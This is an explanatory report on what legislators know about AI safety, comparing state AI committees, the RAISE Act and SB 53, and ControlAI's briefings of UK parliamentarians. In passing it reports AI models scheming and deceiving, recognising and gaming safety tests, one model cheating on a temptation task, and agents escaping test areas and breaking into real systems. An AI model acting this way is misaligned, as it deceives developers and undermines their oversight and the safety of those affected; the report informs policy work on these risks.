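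An AI system schemes when it hides what it is doing from its developers in order to pursue a different goal. To do this, it needs only a goal and the ability to work out that concealment would serve it. Some people García Martínez met assumed that it would also have to be conscious or evil. A member who believes this may dismiss the FRONTIER Act's clause on models that deceive their developers as science fiction.

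Many legislators probably also assume that engineers can read an AI model as they read other software. García Martínez's stock explanation is that AI is "grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, while a model learns from large amounts of data, and engineers can tell little about how it works by looking at the resulting network. Legislators who don't know this may expect an auditor to open up a model and find the dangerous part.

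A staffer also told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones. García Martínez says this view is relatively common. It is the easiest of these mistakes to correct, since someone can demonstrate a current model in a few minutes.

These are anecdotes, and the people who recorded them campaign for AI safety laws, so they are likely to remember the mistakes that make those laws harder to pass. A company's lobbyists would probably remember more cases of legislators overestimating what AI can do.

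Parliamentarians in briefings sometimes disagree for reasons other than misunderstanding. Some suspect that chief executives talk about extinction to attract investment, which García Martínez calls a fair concern. Others doubt that a state could control advanced AI when it can't get suicide videos taken off the internet. This is a judgement about government, so more technical knowledge might not change it.

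### Using chatbots

In summer 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill whose summary included the words "Claude responded:" because a staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, drew on interviews with more than two dozen members and staffers and found that congressional offices use chatbots for speeches, constituents' letters, hearing questions and amendments. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey says in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant* that he uses chatbots where he once used Google search.

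The House and Senate both allow Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work, but only the House has cleared Anthropic's Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and its offices use about half of them. Each Senate employee can have one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. NPR reported in September 2026 that Senate offices may not use the most advanced tools. Neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools, so outsiders can't easily check how far members' experience lags behind what the public can buy.

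Using even the best chatbot teaches people little about the risks of frontier AI. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, and customers can add further limits. The House's Copilot, for example, refuses to criticise parties or politicians. A staffer who runs into that refusal doesn't learn what the underlying model could do without those limits. The FRONTIER Act deals with risks such as stolen model weights and loss of control, which people don't encounter in ordinary chatbot use. Evaluators look for dangerous behaviour by removing a model's safeguards, repeating a task many times, or giving the model tools and letting it work alone for hours.

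Everyday use can also lead people to underestimate or overestimate AI. The staffer with the chicken recipes had tried ChatGPT and concluded that AI was weak. Tuberville compared using it to talking to an expert, though he added that you can't know whether it is completely right.

Still, users do learn something. Staffers told the Post's reporters that chatbots occasionally invent bills. Someone who has caught a chatbot doing this is more likely to ask hard questions when an agency wants to use one to decide benefit claims. But most of the staffers were using chatbots without knowing their own chamber's rules on AI, which in the House forbid putting constituents' information into a chatbot or letting one finalise legislation.

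### Which risks state committees write about

Written reports provide evidence that doesn't depend on self-ratings or a campaigner's memory. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI, and that 18 of these had published reports. It recorded every risk that each committee mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, mostly research literature.

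| Risk | Research documents | State committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
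| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

The committees covered discrimination and fraud about as often as researchers did, and unequal performance much more often. They hardly covered the dangers that the Great American AI Act defines as catastrophic. None of the 18 committees mentioned the risk in the first row, and chance is a poor explanation for this. If each committee had been as likely to mention that risk as the research documents were, the probability of none mentioning it would be about 1 in 130,000.

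The design of the comparison explains part of the difference. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that they compared general reports with literature chosen because it classifies risks, and people who classify risks try to list them all. Some committees also had narrow tasks. Wisconsin's studied the workforce and Indiana's studied state agencies' use of AI, so neither had much reason to discuss biological weapons. Many of the reports date from 2023 or 2024, and one from 2020. Governors set up some of the committees, so the reports aren't purely legislators' work.

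The search also stopped at the first relevant committee in each state, and for California it found a 2023 report on generative AI. In June 2025 a report commissioned by California's governor warned of biological and nuclear misuse, and three months later the state enacted a safety law for large AI developers, according to Stanford HAI. The figures therefore understate what legislators in at least one important state knew.

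Even so, the pattern is probably real. The committees concentrated on harms from systems that agencies, employers and schools were already buying, the harms state officials are most likely to encounter. They also discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and some never defined AI. One committee recommended that the state "enact legal protections against misuse of AI", which leaves nearly all the work to whoever drafts the law.

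### What a real test would measure

None of these sources reports how many legislators answered a factual question correctly. A person who feels "adequately informed" is comparing what they know with what they think the job requires. A county official who expects only to approve a chatbot for the permit office may feel well prepared, while a senator who has studied frontier AI for a year may feel less prepared than before because they have learned how much is unsettled. Training could therefore improve people's knowledge while lowering their self-ratings. Self-reports also can't show which subjects people misunderstand. Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys identify where officials feel least informed and track changes in their competence.

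A proper test would begin with factual questions, such as whether a threshold on training computation includes the computation a model uses to answer questions. It would ask people how confident they were in each answer, because being confidently wrong is more dangerous than admitting you don't know. It would also mix a few invented terms with real ones to see who claims to recognise the invented ones.

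Legislators need more than factual recall, so the test should also include tasks from the job. Examiners could show members two versions of a definition and ask which would cover a particular model, or give them a company's statement that its model passed its safety tests and ask what they would want to know next. Members could do each task once alone and once with staff, since legislators rarely decide technical questions by themselves. An office with an ignorant member and an excellent staffer may do better than one where both know a little.

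Recruiting participants would be the hardest part of testing what legislators know about AI. Politicians have little to gain from taking a test whose results might leak, and those who volunteered would probably be the most confident. Researchers could promise anonymity, invite a random sample, publish the response rate, and report results for members and staff separately.

Researchers could instead score the questions members ask at public hearings, which wouldn't require anyone's cooperation. But staff often write those questions, and one congressional subcommittee has used AI to help generate them, according to the Post. So a sharp question about a company's safety tests may no longer be evidence that anyone in the office understands those tests.

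## What a legislator needs to understand about AI safety

Legislators voting on AI need to know the facts that affect which rule makes sense. They don't need to know how to build a model, just as they don't need to know how to run a clinical trial to vote on drug safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) collects most of these facts. It is part of a series that began after a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. The report recommends no policies, which makes it easier to use in a divided committee. Its evidence ends in December 2025, so its figures on what models can do are more out of date than its explanations.

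### How developers make a model

Developers train a frontier model on data instead of writing it line by line. A language model begins as a network of simple computing units joined by connections, whose strengths are numbers called weights. Developers give the network a huge amount of text and have it predict each next word. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network predicts well and has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

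Nobody chose the model's individual weights or knows what most of them do. When the model misbehaves, its developer can't fix it by deleting a faulty line of code. The developer can retrain it on better examples, filter its answers or limit what it can access, and then test whether the behaviour has stopped. Bengio and colleagues note that models sometimes gain new abilities that nobody predicted.

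A bill that requires a company to certify that its model will never do a certain thing demands a promise no developer can honestly make. A company can provide records of its tests and their results, the limits it put around the model, and its plans if those limits fail. When a legislature also wants a real explanation of a decision, such as an agency's refusal of a disability benefit, it has to keep this kind of model out of the decision or require an official to decide and give reasons.

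### Fast and uneven progress

By the end of 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, according to Bengio and colleagues, the limit was under ten minutes. Agents have since gone well beyond half an hour. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawing on research on more than 30 frontier systems, describes the pace as extraordinary. A legislator who hears a claim about what AI can or can't do should first ask when somebody last checked it.

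Progress is also uneven, or "jagged". In 2025 leading models answered International Mathematical Olympiad questions at gold-medal level but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. We can expect a person who solves such problems to be able to count, but we can't assume the same of AI. Developers fix particular weaknesses, but an official buying a system still can't infer from its exam results that it will handle housing applications well.

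AI progress is fast, so a bill needs to name someone who can revise its technical thresholds and specify how often to revise them. Progress is also uneven, which is why a rule about using AI in hospitals or courts should require testing the AI on the actual job it will do.

### Different risks, different rules

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks by cause: people use AI maliciously, AI malfunctions, or its widespread use disrupts society. They treat loss of control as a kind of malfunction, but legislators do better to consider it separately, because the rules that prevent ordinary malfunctions do little to prevent it.

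Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm, such as a fraudster, a hacker or a would-be poisoner. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Rules against misuse can require such safeguards, make companies check who their customers are, or control the laboratory supplies that an attacker would also need. The hardest choice is how to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers can't recall these models, so a rule has to take effect before release to work.

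In an ordinary malfunction, a model causes harm that nobody intended, for example by inventing a legal precedent, writing faulty code or giving a patient bad advice. It helps to test the model for the particular job and to make clear whether the developer or the organization using it, such as a hospital, is responsible. Many bills also require a human to check the output, but this protection is weakened because people who rely on AI tools tend to trust the answers without much scrutiny (automation bias).

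Loss of control means an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Checking customers doesn't help here, because loss of control can happen without a customer being involved. It could also begin at the developer before the model is released to the public, so a law whose duties begin at release would not cover it.

Wider social harm may occur without a faulty model or a single incident. Early evidence showed no effect of AI on total employment, but some decline in demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. Legislators concerned about such harms will mostly need employment, education and consumer law. A safety statute that measures harm only in deaths and dollars won't cover them. Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier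 scholarship arguing that regulating by predicted risk can obscure the harms that are hardest to quantify.

The same ability can fall under several of these headings. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, and an AI agent might use that skill without being asked. A legislator reading a clause on cyberattacks should check which of these cases it covers.

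### What a safety test can miss

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test ability, evaluators might ask a model to break into a practice computer network. To test behaviour, they might give it a long task with a warning or a temptation built in. Either test can reveal a danger, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is safe. The evaluators may have phrased the task badly, given the model too little time, or failed to think of the right test. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

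Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the AI Security Institute warns more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

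In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered its score. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Perhaps a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of whether it can finish the job continues past a warning it would otherwise obey.

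A small experiment on an Anthropic model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a task built to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice told it in one added line that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the two findings suggest that the error can run in either direction and differs between models, so no legislature could write a standard correction for it into law.

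A statute should therefore treat a passed test as one piece of evidence. It can require companies to compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI did, give outside evaluators proper access, and keep monitoring their systems after release. A clause that only requires companies to "test for safety" lets them decide what counts as a test.

### Where experts disagree

Experts broadly agree that AI enables fraud and helps hackers, because investigators have documented cases of both. They disagree about how severe the largest risks are and how soon they might arrive. The senior advisers to the international report included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers who expect the pace of human and organizational change to determine AI's effects.

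People who think the danger is severe and near point out that developers can't yet guarantee that a model will pursue the goals they intend. Models can also work on their own for longer than before and are better at detecting when they are being tested. Companies use them to help develop the next models, which could shorten the time between a first warning and a disaster. If a system became able to resist correction, developers might not get another chance to fix it. On this view, if a legislature waits for proof, it will be too late to prevent a disaster.

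Sceptics reply that the evidence for the worst outcomes comes largely from theory, modelling and laboratory studies. High test scores often overstate how useful a model is in a real workplace. Carrying out a dangerous plan also involves physical obstacles, such as obtaining and handling a pathogen. Sceptics argue that institutions would have time to notice problems and respond, and that heavy rules written now could protect today's big companies or lock in poor methods.

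Much of the dispute is about whether smaller failures will give enough warning of large ones. If they will, a legislature can collect incident reports and tighten the rules as it learns; otherwise, it needs to set limits before it has the evidence. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that AI agents at several organisations took actions in tests in 2026 that their operators had not intended. These incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure theory. But they were also early warnings, which the institute used to tighten its security, roughly as sceptics would expect.

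Another key uncertainty is how much AI will speed up AI research. The international report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. A legislator can't settle this question, and an expert who claims to settle it in a hearing is probably overconfident.

Members who disagree about how likely the danger is can still agree on some laws. Reporting duties are light enough for both sides to accept, while the case for licences and enforced delays depends more on the danger being near. Both sides can sometimes agree on a conditional rule, in which the legislature decides now what a developer must do if a test finds a specified ability. A member who thinks the test will never find that ability gives up little by voting for the rule.

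### The policy tools

**Disclosure** rules require companies to publish how they assess danger and what they found. They cost little and let outsiders compare companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two state laws on frontier AI compared below, both rely heavily on disclosure. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that an earlier version of SB 53 set no specific standards for a company's safety plans. The final law lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague.

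**Incident reporting** rules require a company to tell the government when something has gone wrong. Aviation regulators have learned a great deal from such reports, largely because they also hear about near misses. The value of reporting depends on which events must be reported and whether anyone notices them.

In an **audit**, an outsider checks the company's claims. The auditor needs access to the model and a standard to judge it against, and the standards for catastrophic risks are still immature. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe their use of third parties, which is much weaker than requiring an audit.

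**Liability** lets victims recover their losses in court. A great advantage is that the company has to think about what might go wrong, so the legislature doesn't have to foresee each danger. The legislature must still decide whether victims have to prove carelessness and whether companies have to carry insurance. Liability works better for harm caused by faulty medical software than for a pandemic.

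**Licensing** requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. It puts the burden of proof on the company, as drug approval does, and needs a regulator with the expertise and political backing to refuse. Legislators should distinguish licensing from registration. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts, but nobody has to judge whether the model is safe.

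**Pacing** limits how quickly developers may move from one generation of models to the next, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would. This allows more time for testing. Its supporters have to explain how a government would detect a violation, what the extra time is for, and what happens if foreign developers don't wait.

Even good rules won't prevent every incident, so legislators also need to consider resilience, such as better protection for hospitals and power grids. Spending on resilience is useful whichever experts turn out to be right.

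### Two incident-reporting laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and signed an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The comparison below uses the bill text from the New York State Senate and the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The information on California's penalties comes from Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

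| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| What starts the clock | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did | Discovering the incident |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
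| Who receives the usual report | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Whom the attorney general can fine | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation |
| First yearly summary | From January 2028 | From January 2027 |

New York and California set different reporting deadlines, but the event that starts the clock may matter as much. Suppose a company's engineers have solid grounds on 3 March to believe that an incident has happened, and its lawyers finish a full investigation on 21 March. In New York the report is due on 6 March. In California it is due on 18 March if the engineers "discovered" the incident, but the company might argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers finished, which would move the deadline to 5 April.

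The RAISE Act requires frontier developers to report incidents regardless of their revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms. The fines apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, which is how people often describe the whole act. A well-funded startup could train a frontier model before earning much, and it would have to report an incident, but the attorney general could not fine it under the act for failing to report. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company that grows very quickly may escape the fines for months. For a company just over the threshold, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

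The deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which both laws define in the same way. It covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

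An agent that is supposed to attack a practice network could instead get onto the internet and break into a real company's computers, causing $5 million in damage and no injuries. In that case, there is no unauthorized access to the model's weights, the damage is far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk, and the loss of control hurts no one. Unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes, the developer probably doesn't have to report anything in either state, so the difference between the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines doesn't matter.

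The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would probably have covered this case. Its broader definition of "safety incident" included a model acting without a user's request, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A summary in the National Law Review also lists critical failures of a developer's controls and unauthorised use of a model. The maximum fines were ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

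The narrower definition makes serious incidents easier to notice. A chatbot that ignores an instruction is also acting without a user's request, and an office that receives thousands of such reports may overlook the serious one. But a law that mostly covers injuries leaves out near misses, which give regulators evidence of danger without anyone being hurt. A legislature could apply the urgent deadline only to incidents that meet the narrower definition and have companies summarise lesser failures every few months.

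An informed legislator looking at either clause, or at a similar one in a federal bill, would ask:

- Which real events from the past year would this definition cover, and which would it leave out?
- Who decides whether a catastrophic risk has "materially" increased? If the company decides, can anyone check?
- Why this computing threshold and this revenue figure? Which companies are just below them, and who can change the numbers?
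- Who would notice an incident? Does the law make a developer monitor its models and keep records, or only report what it happens to find?
- If an outside evaluator or a customer sees the problem first, when does the developer's clock start?
- Does the office that receives the report employ anyone who can understand it, including at a weekend? Can it order the company to do anything?
- Who can sue, what is the largest penalty, and would a company ever find it cheaper to stay silent?
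- What will legislators themselves see?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The yearly summaries for legislators contain only anonymised, combined information, which may reveal little if there are few incidents. Both states let members of the public report an incident, but the receiving office has to review only the developers' reports. Employees may be the most likely to know about a concealed failure. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision.

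The states also update their laws differently. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them. New York lets its regulators make rules, Gluck notes, so more can change without another vote, and legislators there have more reason to watch the regulator. Both states may accept reports made under a federal rule if that rule is at least substantially equivalent to their own requirements. A member of Congress drafting such a rule should know what the states already require.

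### What members, staffers and specialists each need

Members need to know the main ideas well enough to use them without notes. These include why a developer can't guarantee a model's behaviour, why passing a test doesn't prove a model is safe, and how misuse differs from loss of control. They should also know that serious experts disagree about the largest risks, and understand the downsides of each policy tool. Members should remember to ask who chose a number such as 10²⁶ operations, but they don't need to remember what it means in practice.

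A general staffer needs to be able to analyze a bill in an afternoon by finding the definitions, tracing which duties depend on them, and checking whether the penalties apply to everyone who has those duties. Reading the RAISE Act this way makes it easy to find the gap between its reporting duties and its fines, which a staffer who read only a summary could easily miss. The staffer should also know whom to call about a technical claim, and should ask at least one person with no stake in the answer.

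Summaries are a good place to start, but relying on them alone is risky. Gluck's comparison is clear and useful, but unlike the statutes, it counts cases that cause only loss of property as loss of control and omits the exception for tests designed to provoke deception. An office that relied on it would wrongly think the hypothetical break-in above was reportable.

A committee specialist has to work from the statutory text and know the evidence well enough to challenge it. Much of the job is explaining to members what a bill leaves out. One California State Assembly analysis did this for SB 53, describing it as much narrower than SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, and as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The specialist also has to follow changes between drafts. An earlier version of SB 53 defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths. The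 final law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and because it includes injuries, it covers many more events than halving the number of deaths would have.

The specialist also needs some mathematics. Companies may defend a model with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of one, which argues that a model could not help cybercriminals enough to matter. The fragment had only seven components, but being 95% confident in its conclusion required being about 99.3% confident in each. If a company is 95% sure of each of seven independent claims, and the conclusion needs all of them, it should be only about 70% confident in the conclusion (0.95 to the seventh power). Barrett and colleagues caution that an argument with several separate routes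 to the same conclusion could do better. So when a witness testifies that the company is highly confident in every step, the specialist can pass the chair a note asking how many steps there are and whether the conclusion still holds if one of them is wrong.

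## Briefings and courses for legislators

A briefing is a short meeting in which an outside person or group explains an issue to a legislator or staffer. It fits into an ordinary working day, so a member is much more likely to learn about AI safety from a briefing than from a course. A course lasts a day or more and gives people time to practise, but few members can spare that much time.

ControlAI's briefings of UK parliamentarians are unusually well documented. García Martínez, who leads that work, has published two long accounts of how the group gets meetings, what it says in them and what it got wrong.

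### A ControlAI briefing, step by step

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began in late 2024. García Martínez found that cold emails took little effort and worked better than expected, as long as someone followed them up. Parliamentarians get far more mail than they can answer, so silence often just means that the message is buried under newer ones. Nobody got angry about the reminders, and some people were grateful. García Martínez recommends searching Hansard, the official record of debates, before a meeting to see what the person has already said about AI.

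A ControlAI briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two people from the group usually attend. They open with a one-sentence statement from 2023, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and the names of its signatories. If they simply claimed that AI could wipe out humanity, the listener would ask how, and an adviser from a small campaign group has little authority to answer. They explain who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and point out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians reading the list remark that even Bill Gates is on it.

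This appeal to authority gets people's attention, but the list includes only people who agreed with the sentence, so a legislator who sees nothing else won't learn that other experts doubt it. When someone suspects the chief executives of hyping their products, García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same. That answers the charge of greed, but sincere people can still be wrong.

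The explanation starts from what the listener already knows. García Martínez avoids words such as "AGI" and "jailbreaking", and explains how a model learns before mentioning that it might scheme. ControlAI reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that when a model deceives its users, no engineer programmed it to do so.

Then comes a concrete example. In 2025 the team often used *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming* (2024), by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, because a video of the main results takes less than two minutes and The Times had covered the story. A sceptical MP could object that the researchers had set up the situation. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to wave away, since the target was a real company. OpenAI's agent had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised, according to Ahmed (2026), in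 *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

ControlAI also compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it, and drug companies have to run trials, so ControlAI argues that AI developers shouldn't be exempt. Listeners usually follow this, although García Martínez warns that the conversation can drift into a discussion of bridges. Since no developer can yet guarantee how a frontier model will behave, a strict rule that developers must prove safety first would stop the most advanced models altogether, at least for now. ControlAI would welcome that result, but an MP who agrees with the comparison may not have noticed this consequence.

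Politicians also want to know whether voters care. The team brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run. In the poll, 87% of British respondents supported making developers prove their systems are safe before release. García Martínez keeps the arguments short because parliamentarians who take a position will later have to defend it to colleagues and constituents without notes.

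The main request at the end of the meeting is for the member to support ControlAI's public statement, but a member can also host an event in Parliament or introduce a colleague. After one parliamentarian interrupted an early briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez has tried to mention practical steps sooner.

Parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez judges meetings by what people do afterwards and gives little weight to compliments. Staffers hear new arguments first, because they ask more questions and admit when they are confused. About 80% of the pitch stays the same from one meeting to the next, and the rest is for experiments.

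### The record

García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staffers only. One in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers agreed to support the statement, which had more than 100 supporters by February 2026.

ControlAI describes three stages in the growth of its support. The first few supporters were the hardest to win because nobody wanted to go first. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, the total rose steadily with the number of briefings. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, more constituents wrote in through ControlAI's email tool, and each new signature took less work. In February 2026, the group described its message as spreading "faster and faster".

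The published totals only partly fit this description.

| Period | Supporters at the end | New supporters per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to mid-May 2025 | about 24 | about 4 |
| Mid-May to early December 2025 | just over 100 | about 11 |
| Early December 2025 to 5 May 2026 | 125 | about 5 |

These rates are rough because the first total assumes that one in three of 70 people signed, and the second uses the date The Guardian reported that support had passed 100. Recruitment does seem to have sped up in the second half of 2025, about when ControlAI says it did, but then it slowed by about half. In August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page still gave the figure as "over 125". Perhaps the group had reached most of the people who were easy to persuade. Its staff had also moved on to other requests and countries, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the method had stopped working.

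The 125 figure comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. The post discloses these ties, and also that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer and that ControlAI commented on a draft. It reports that about 48.5% of previously uncommitted politicians signed after a meeting, up from the earlier figure of one in three.

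If that figure is right, many supporters signed without a meeting that changed their minds. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with one uncommitted politician, the meetings would account for only about 78 signatures (48.5% of 160), leaving about 47 others. The post attributes only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails. Most of the rest probably came from politicians who followed colleagues or read about the campaign. That fits ControlAI's account of support spreading through Parliament, but it also makes many of the signatures poor evidence of what legislators learn from a briefing.

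lgonza also compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and ranked it among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. The closest match was the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on the European Union that signed up 87 MPs in its first year. However, ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and peers make up about half of the rest. That leaves about 46 MPs in roughly a year and a half, so the People's Pledge recruited MPs two to three times as fast. It had big advantages, including a popular cause, a wealthy chairman and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days.

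The claim that briefings are more efficient than grassroots campaigning is also shaky. ControlAI had three people doing this work and recruited about 31 parliamentarians a year per person. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that relies on pressure from constituents, recruited about 45 a year with one or two staff on parliamentary work, or between 22 and 45 per person, so either campaign could be more efficient. Still, ControlAI's three-person team started with no contacts and persuaded 125 politicians to publicly support a statement about human extinction.

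### What a signature means

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, but doesn't mention a ban. ControlAI aims to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any person, company or country. It says that as supporters came to understand the problem better, its conversations with them moved towards a prohibition. A critic could say that ControlAI starts with an easy request and works up to a hard one.

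The views of Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, show how wide a range of positions the statement allows. Berger told Ahmed that racing towards superintelligence was an existential risk and that regulation had to be global. This is a clear explanation in Berger's own words, as García Martínez hopes for. But Berger also complained that the UK was being left behind in AI development, and counted serious investment in British AI as part of success. The two views are compatible, since specialised AI and superintelligence are different things, but they would lead to very different votes on a bill that restricted the computing power British developers need.

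Support for a ban is easier to interpret. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter in September 2026 asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back one. In May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed the milder statement. If most of the letter's signatories came from that group, a large majority of the statement's Westminster supporters also backed a ban. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

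Signatories have also used parliamentary procedure, which takes more effort than adding a name. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI model in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. On 19 November Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records an earlier short debate in the Lords, which Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened by calling superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity.

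These actions show that some legislators stayed with the subject for more than a year. They are weaker evidence of understanding, because ControlAI contributed to the amendment and drew up the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill covers AI that could seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the authorities. A well-briefed MP would ask how anyone could tell that a system has this ability before it is built. To address this, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would have the government monitor and restrict earlier stages of development as well. That leaves the hard questions of which stages to include and who decides. Sobel may well have good answers, but a signature or a speech doesn't show whether he does.

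It is also unknown how many of these politicians would have become interested anyway. AI agents broke into companies and government systems during 2026, which gave MPs good reason to ask questions. ControlAI itself attributes some of the interest to sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

The group also uses this method abroad. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counted 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, and the website's figure for August was more than 400 across the US, UK, Canada and Germany. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. More than 30 have given their support, and the work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. In the US, ControlAI advertises briefings for "over 100" members of Congress and staff, but lgonza's breakdown lists only 18 members, plus staff at more than 90 offices. Staff may be the better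 audience, since they do much of the work on bills.

### Whether to open with extinction

Staffers and MPs who saw ControlAI's draft statement warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and García Martínez nearly believed them. ControlAI concluded that it should count how many people give the same feedback, and require much more evidence before dropping a central message than before changing a minor one.

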